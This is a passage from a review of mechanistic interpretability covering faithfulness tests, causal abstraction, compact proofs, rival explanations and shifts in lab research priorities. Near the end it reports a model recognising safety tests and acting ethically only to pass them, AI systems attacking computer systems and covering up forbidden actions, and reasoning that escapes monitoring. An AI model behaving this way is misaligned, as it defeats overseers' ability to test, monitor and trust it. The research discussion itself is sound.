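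The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit passes a test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a proposed circuit and replaced everything else in the model. The circuit preserved 33% of the model's predictions when the rest was replaced with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs. The necessity score for the same parts varied by only seven points, probably because that test replaces far less of the model.

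*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The circuit's score depended on the replacement values and on whether the researchers removed whole parts or single connections. It also rose with the number of texts used to calculate the averages. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone typically did better than the whole model. With a different ablation, researchers might have found a different circuit and inferred a different algorithm from it.

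Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with averages, as they did in their sparse models, is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, the method that exposed gaps in the simple account of induction heads. But they found that using averages gives more complete circuits than swapping activations between paired prompts. For example, a neuron that detects that a verb comes next may have the same activation after "The parents" and "The parent". Swapping its activation between the two prompts would then change nothing, so a researcher would miss the neuron.

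### Swapping one value between two inputs

Swapping is most informative when a researcher has a definite algorithm in mind and can work out what each swap should do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that suits this well. A network receives four items and has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: both pairs match, or neither does. One possible algorithm first checks each pair, then compares the two results. To test whether a network stores the result for the first pair, a researcher runs it on one input but inserts the activations that supposedly hold this result from another input:

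| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 5 | No | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 2, 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 3, 4, 5, 5 with the first result from 1, 1, 2, 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither input normally leads to "yes", so a "yes" after the swap is good evidence for the algorithm. It also counts against some alternatives. If the swapped activations held only a copy of the first number, the network would in effect receive 1, 4, 5, 5 and should still answer "no".

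The hypothesised value may be spread across several neurons. In the earlier example of a rotated network, two stored numbers each mix a and b, and the output should be a. Suppose a = 4 and b = 2 in the first input, and a = 1 and b = 6 in the second. Running the network on the first input, but replacing only the first stored number with its value from the second input, gives an output of about 0.02, which is neither value of a. Undoing the rotation, replacing a, and then rotating back gives 1, as expected.

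### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns such swaps into a general definition. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables that meets two conditions:

1. Every combination of values that the variables can take corresponds to some possible activations.
2. Changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

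*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for the field, partly to rule out explanations that sound plausible but have no connection to what happens inside a model.

Researchers usually transform a layer's activations h with a reversible function φ, such as a rotation. They assign some of the resulting coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables, swap in their values from another input, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a suitable φ. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A perfect score on every possible swap would be very strong evidence for the explanation, but researchers can usually test only a sample.

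### A written standard, applied to a logic problem

Interchange intervention accuracy still compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, want an explanation to match the network's internal states as well. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, and require one function that translates activations into the explanation's variables and another that translates them back. The explanation then has to satisfy four conditions, or axioms, on all but a small share of inputs:

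| | Internal states match | Output stays the same after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps up to a given point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The second row is necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

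Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B" and "not A or C", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Each problem had ten conditions and up to five variables. The model answered 99.76% of new problems correctly.

They found that the model works in two stages:

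1. The first block reads the conditions. At the second variable of each condition, the attention head mostly attends to that variable and the one before it, and so brings the two together.
2. The second block tests possible solutions. Of its 512 neurons, 34 matter, and they respond to problems that particular choices of true and false would satisfy. Strong activation in any one of them is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

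The model therefore tries possible solutions, although much faster methods exist for 2-SAT. This is practical with five variables, which allow 32 combinations, but fifty variables would allow about 10¹⁵.

The researchers described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron fires if any solution on its list works. Some working solutions make a neuron less active, however, and the other description uses decision trees, which can represent this too.

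| Description of the neurons | Problems where the internal states don't match | Problems where the final answer doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of solutions | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

These are upper estimates. A problem counts as a mismatch in the middle column if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong. The simpler description predicts the answers better but the neurons worse, so someone who checked only the answers would have chosen the less faithful description.

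The axioms leave researchers some freedom in how to translate activations. Palumbo and colleagues counted any activation above 0.5 as "on", but when they put a predicted "on" neuron back into the model, they gave it an activation of 2. Without this boost, the decision trees changed the model's answer on almost 25% of problems instead of 1.3%.

A similar problem arose when researchers checked the 2023 account of modular addition. The account matched perfectly when they treated two internal states as the same if both had the same effects on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed on every input. It may have failed because, as later work found, the network's neurons don't start from a pure Clock. Either way, whether an explanation passes depends partly on which differences researchers choose to ignore.

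### Proofs that use the explanation

All these tests normally use a sample of inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs that the models are right at least a certain percentage of the time. They trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

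The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, largely regardless of which number comes last.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run them all and obtain the exact accuracy. Such a proof requires no understanding, but it is very long. Knowing how the model works makes shorter proofs possible:

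| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Free numbers left unexplained | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its paths | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The second proof only checks inputs made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on the relevant simple inputs, it must also be right on an input with four different numbers. The third proof groups many of these cases and assumes the worst case for any differences it doesn't track. In effect, it replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible, much as VPD searches for harmful ablations.

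This makes the guarantee a test of the explanation. A wrong explanation leaves a lot unexplained, and the proof must assume that all of it does harm. Some of the short proofs replaced the whole table of attention scores with the largest component of its singular value decomposition. Their guarantees tended to be better for models where this component was more dominant, so a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) considers the method valuable because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

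But the shorter proofs also guaranteed much less, even though the models were almost always right. Small errors are the main reason. A hundred random errors of 0.1 typically add up to about 1 because many of them cancel, but a proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices of the attention table one by one, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, a good explanation of a large network might never lead to a useful proof.

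### Why several explanations may pass

Even an explanation that passes every practical test may have rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, present evidence for an argument with four steps:

1. Researchers accept an explanation because it passes certain tests.
2. Several explanations of the same behaviour in the same network can pass with perfect scores.
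3. Some of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different steps or locate the same steps in different places.
4. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

For the second step, they trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so it was small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They tried to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 descriptions per circuit that fitted the activations.

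They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 placements with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

Rival algorithms can compute the same function through different intermediate results. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are 1, the intermediate results in the first version, "a or b" and "a and b", are both 1, while those in the second are both 0.

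As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one description. In part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

The evidence for the second step is strong for these networks, but XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added. A richer task should rule out more explanations. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. The circuits also only had to work with the rest of the network deleted, and stricter ablations might have eliminated many of them.

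The third step is weaker. A network may contain two circuits that can each compute XOR and act as backups for each other, like the two attention heads that were each sufficient. The right explanation would then include both circuits. But this doesn't help when the two explanations are incompatible descriptions of the same neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether researchers need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so, but they would give up the original aim of finding out which algorithm the network uses.

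### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result about causal abstraction. If the map φ can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- some activations in each layer would lead to each possible output; and
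- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, this works because the input can be identified from each layer's activations. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and then set the activations so that the network outputs the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm, while the network may do something entirely different.

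Gradient descent can find such maps. One experiment used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm being tested checks the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, this algorithm perfectly fitted Pythia models with random weights, although these models can't do the task.

One result suggests testing the map on names it hadn't seen in training. The map scored low on sentences with such names, though it should have worked on them if it had captured a real mechanism for handling names. Testing on new sentences with familiar names wasn't enough to reveal the problem.

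### Limiting the map, preferring simplicity, comparing classes

The most common way to avoid the problem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map came close to a perfect score only at about the point in training when the model learned the task. This suggests that linear maps compute less of the answer themselves than more flexible maps do. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The restriction also assumes that networks store their variables linearly, so researchers could reject the right algorithm if a network doesn't. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they can't formally justify the preference.

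Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation in their networks, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. In the 2-SAT model, the simpler description of the neurons was the less faithful one. Simplicity seems more useful for limiting the map, where extra complexity can hide the whole algorithm, than for choosing between two short explanations.

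Sun and Toneva try to avoid choosing between explanations by comparing whole classes of networks instead of single circuits. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To generate more members of a class, they alter parts of a network that don't affect the behaviour. Many circuits that differ only in such details could then count as one explanation.

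This answers part of the argument from non-uniqueness, but researchers must first decide which parts don't matter, which is one of the disputed choices. The scores can also be hard to interpret when nobody knows the true algorithm. Sun and Toneva could check their scores for the hand-written sorting and counting programs against known algorithms, but they couldn't do this for GPT-2. When they compared how it predicts the next token with how it names parts of speech, they got an average score of 0.48 out of 1. The score was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which fits their guess that these depend mostly on grammar.

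## Whether a large network can be read as a whole, and whether it is worth trying

Nobody has explained a whole language model in the way that Nanda and colleagues explained their network for adding modulo 113. The hope of doing so one day rests on four premises:

1. A large model has a description that people can follow and that is much shorter than its weights.
2. The methods researchers have, or improved versions of them, would find it.
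3. The work would be affordable.
4. The understanding would be worth the cost.

Some researchers have given up on complete reverse engineering because they doubt that a readable description exists, and others because they think a partial one is enough.

### How short could a description be?

Small networks, such as those that do modular addition, are the best evidence that readable descriptions exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a more general claim, the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

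A language model can't memorise all its training text, so it must have found patterns in it. This makes the weights a shorter description of the text, but it doesn't establish the hypothesis, because it doesn't follow that the weights themselves have a shorter description.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a large network can be read as a whole. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If such a summary existed, they argue, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the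 problem would have been solved long ago.

Requiring the description to fit in a paragraph is too strict, though. A one-gigabyte description would be a thousandth the size of a terabyte of weights. It would run to about 170 million words, or five and a half years of full-time reading, which is too much for one person but not for a team.

The argument about smaller models is also weaker than it looks, because an explanation can rely on what the reader already knows. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 incoming and outgoing weights. If it fires on text about Colorado, the word "Colorado" may describe it well, but only to someone who knows what Colorado is, so an engineer couldn't replace the neuron with the word.

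Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. They think models need much of their complexity for cases that no simple rule covers, and that a summary would leave those cases out. Suppose a model uses a thousand rules for 99% of text and a million others for the rest. An account of the thousand would be accurate for most text, but it would not reveal a dangerous behaviour that depended on one of the million. Larger models need more neurons per token, which is at least compatible with this view.

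Even a very large number of special rules could be readable the way an encyclopedia is, by looking things up. Reading a whole model would then mean being able to look up any part of it and trust the entry. This only works if the entries are separate enough to be understood on their own.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why large networks may not be readable as a whole, even with a perfect list of features. The features would still affect one another through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them separate. A "virtual weight" measures how strongly one feature affects another through the stream. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, reading one feature picks up 0.31 of its neighbour, although nothing in the task connects them. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights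 if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

A million features in one layer and a million in a later one have a trillion possible connections between them, as many as all the weights in Kimi K2. A description in terms of features could therefore be longer than the weights unless researchers can discard most of the connections. Some evidence suggests they can. In Claude Haiku 3.5, many of these connections, called virtual weights, linked features that were never active together across millions of tokens. In an earlier toy model, how much a weight affected the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement.

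Turner and colleagues then studied a one-layer transformer trained on real text, and scored each connection by how much it changes the outputs and whether the change helps. Deleting the interference would ideally leave a sparse model that people could read. But a connection that matters in one text out of a million will look like interference in most samples, so shortening the description this way could remove the same exceptions that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

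*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a different objection, that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it there. The same is true of many ordinary programs, such as MD5, but people can still learn things from their code that they couldn't learn from any single run. The objection is stronger for an AI agent acting in the world, because its behavior depends on events that aren't in its weights.

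### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

The usual methods might miss a readable description even if one exists. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this for neuroscience by applying its standard methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and built a simulator that could run the original games.

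Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal. The simulator gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes per simulated second. They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses its arithmetic unit to carry it out on numbers held in registers, and repeats.

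In one analysis, an algorithm sorted the transistors into types using only their connections. Some of the resulting groups had real functions, such as storing the chip's state from one clock tick to the next. Jonas and Kording found this superficially impressive but of little help in understanding the processor.

They also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start:

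| Effect of removing a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and only Donkey Kong happened to depend on it. A neuroscientist who got similar results from a brain might wrongly conclude that those parts specialise in Donkey Kong.

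Jonas and Kording also studied when individual transistors switch on, how their activity is related, and the chip's overall activity. They found plenty of structure, some of it surprisingly similar to what neuroscientists find in brains, but did not learn how the chip processes information. Interpretability could fail in the same way, because reading the texts that activate a neuron is close to studying when a transistor switches on, and ablation is the same experiment as removing a transistor.

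Interpretability researchers often reply, correctly, that they can measure and alter a network far more easily than anyone can a brain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the study of training. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". This access doesn't resolve Jonas and Kording's objection, because they could also measure and alter everything in the simulated chip.

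A better reply is that they ran the wrong experiments. They observed the chip only while it ran complete games, and they acknowledge that they would have learned more by removing transistors if the processor had repeated a single operation. An interpretability researcher can easily make a model repeat one operation, for instance by giving it thousands of sums. Researchers can also swap values between inputs to test a specific hypothesis, for example that certain wires carry the second number in an addition. They would learn much more about the wires from a successful test than from seeing a game fail without them.

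Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on known systems first, and interpretability researchers now do this with transformers compiled from RASP programs and with hand-written networks. The results are encouraging for small networks and for tasks where the researcher can guess what to look for. Nobody has shown that the methods would find an unsuspected algorithm in a large model, or single out one description when several incompatible ones pass the tests.

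### Paying for millions of explanations

In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, finding the responsible parts took months of intensive work, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Nobody could work through a whole model at that speed. Llama-3.1-8B has almost 459,000 neurons, and a person who spent half an hour on each would need about 115 years of full-time work.

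AI agents have changed this calculation. Cammarata expects researchers to study networks directly by running experiments "at agentic scale", and Tigges and colleagues used agents to experiment on neurons and describe them. If an agent could do this for a dollar per neuron, describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would cost less than half a million dollars. Writing the descriptions is no longer the main expense, at least for a small model.

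Checking the descriptions is harder. If 5% were wrong, that would be about 23,000 descriptions, and nobody would know which ones. Some errors appear only on new kinds of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which the sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to follow a clear pattern. On another collection of text, the same neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences.

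Accurate descriptions may also fail to distinguish parts that do different things. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features for "green". Both were active on the same word of the prompt, responded most strongly to similar examples and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature dealt with the codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

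They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average:

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
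| The texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given the information researchers usually rely on, Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than chance. The researchers made the test hard by choosing features that looked alike, and ten groups are a small sample. But the improvement came from knowing what a feature connects to, so an agent that describes each part on its own is likely to miss what matters most.

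Someone also has to combine the descriptions. The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. The neurons in most pairs probably have nothing to do with each other, but a reader can't tell from a list of separate descriptions which ones do. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook criticise much research on explaining AI for dividing systems into pieces without showing how the systems work as a whole. They want researchers to coordinate several discovery strategies, as life scientists do, to find out how a network is organised.

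Agents could attempt this too, but people would then depend on systems they don't understand to explain other systems they don't understand. Tests that don't require trusting the agents reduce this problem. If an explanation implies that a certain edit will make a model answer in French, anyone can make the edit and check. The amount of work therefore depends partly on how many such tests a complete explanation would need, and no one has a good estimate of that number.

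### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. It had already reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the team's new approach, which is to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks.

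The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found one direction in the activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand how the rest of the model worked.

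DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mostly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active units. It improved this measure but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. It learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable units would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

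Nanda and colleagues say that complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, though they don't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop trying. They also say that the field's useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, said more bluntly that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

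Critics of the new approach worry that it favors whatever work performs best on a task, whether or not anyone understands the model better. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this happens because interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that never look inside the model. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risks should generally prefer them.

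Both sides have a point, but the Claude Sonnet 4.5 example also shows the limits of partial understanding. Subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem, and researchers measured the 8% rate after this particular correction. They would need to know much more about the model to say how it would behave if it were completely unaware of being tested.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did more than any other to make complete understanding the field's goal, announced a change in its own priorities on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on breaking models down into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes what models are thinking at other levels of detail.

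Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers have caught many problems by reading models' written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators need to find out quickly what the model was thinking during that particular event.

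Both announcements are decisions about how to spend the next year or two, and neither refutes the case for complete accounts. DeepMind's researchers doubt that a complete account is within reach. Lindsey's reasons would apply even if it were, because a method that takes ten years doesn't help to investigate an incident from last month.

### Fashion and evidence

Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, thinks the field has adopted and dropped methods too quickly. In August 2024, when many people treated interpretability and sparse autoencoders as the same thing, Potts warned that the autoencoders had no record of success to justify that focus. Potts and colleagues later built AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, and plain prompting did at least as well as any method that changes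 activations. A later paper reported that autoencoders can beat the simple methods.

Potts thinks the retreat of 2025 was no more rational than the earlier enthusiasm, since bad results for one tool are weak evidence about the rest of the field. In Potts's view, DeepMind's team allowed about four years for complete reverse engineering, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400. Potts is also wary of methods that search for causal structure, and wants researchers to test their findings on new cases.

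The proposed remedy is shared benchmarks. Without them, ideas from well-known groups get attention whatever their merits, and outsiders struggle to get noticed. Olah and Adam Jermyn, also of Anthropic, have argued that the field is still working out its goals and needs room to explore without fixed measures. Potts accepts that benchmarks can encourage people to keep polishing old ideas, but replies that they are cheap, since AxBench took a few months and very little money. Benchmarks seem right for testing claims about usefulness, such as steering, but it is less clear what a benchmark for understanding a whole model would measure, since nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

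### Why some researchers still want a complete account

The best argument for completeness is one that Hendrycks and Hiscott use against the field. If the risks lie in rare cases, a partial account will tend to miss them. A monitor built on one direction can detect one kind of thought, and a circuit explains one behaviour. To conclude that a model contains no hidden trigger, researchers would have to account for everything in it, or at least show that the unexplained part can't matter. Kästner and Crook likewise argue that safety requires knowing how a system functions as a whole.

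This is a reason to want a complete account, but it doesn't show that we should expect one. Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the opposite conclusion and recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, and take this to suggest that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. But this approach has the same gap, because researchers have to think of a concept such as honesty before they can look for it.

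Simon and colleagues want to understand networks as a whole without reading them as programs. They predict a theory of training that resembles physics, with simple laws for overall quantities such as a model's performance. Such a theory would deliberately leave out most details, such as what a particular model has learned about Colorado. They see mechanistic interpretability as the biology that would complement this physics, and hope the theory will give it firmer foundations.

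Researchers who still aim for complete accounts of networks mostly try to make the task easier first. Gao and colleagues train models with few connections, Bushnaq and colleagues break weights into simpler pieces, and Turner and colleagues look for connections they can ignore. Cammarata thinks the task was always easier than it looked, and describes the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that Cammarata mostly understands. Barez and colleagues list both ambitious and pragmatic interpretability among six current approaches.

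A complete account of even a small language model would show that a readable description exists and that current methods can find it, at least at that size. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is a natural candidate for such an account, although they didn't try to explain every piece behind even a single prediction.
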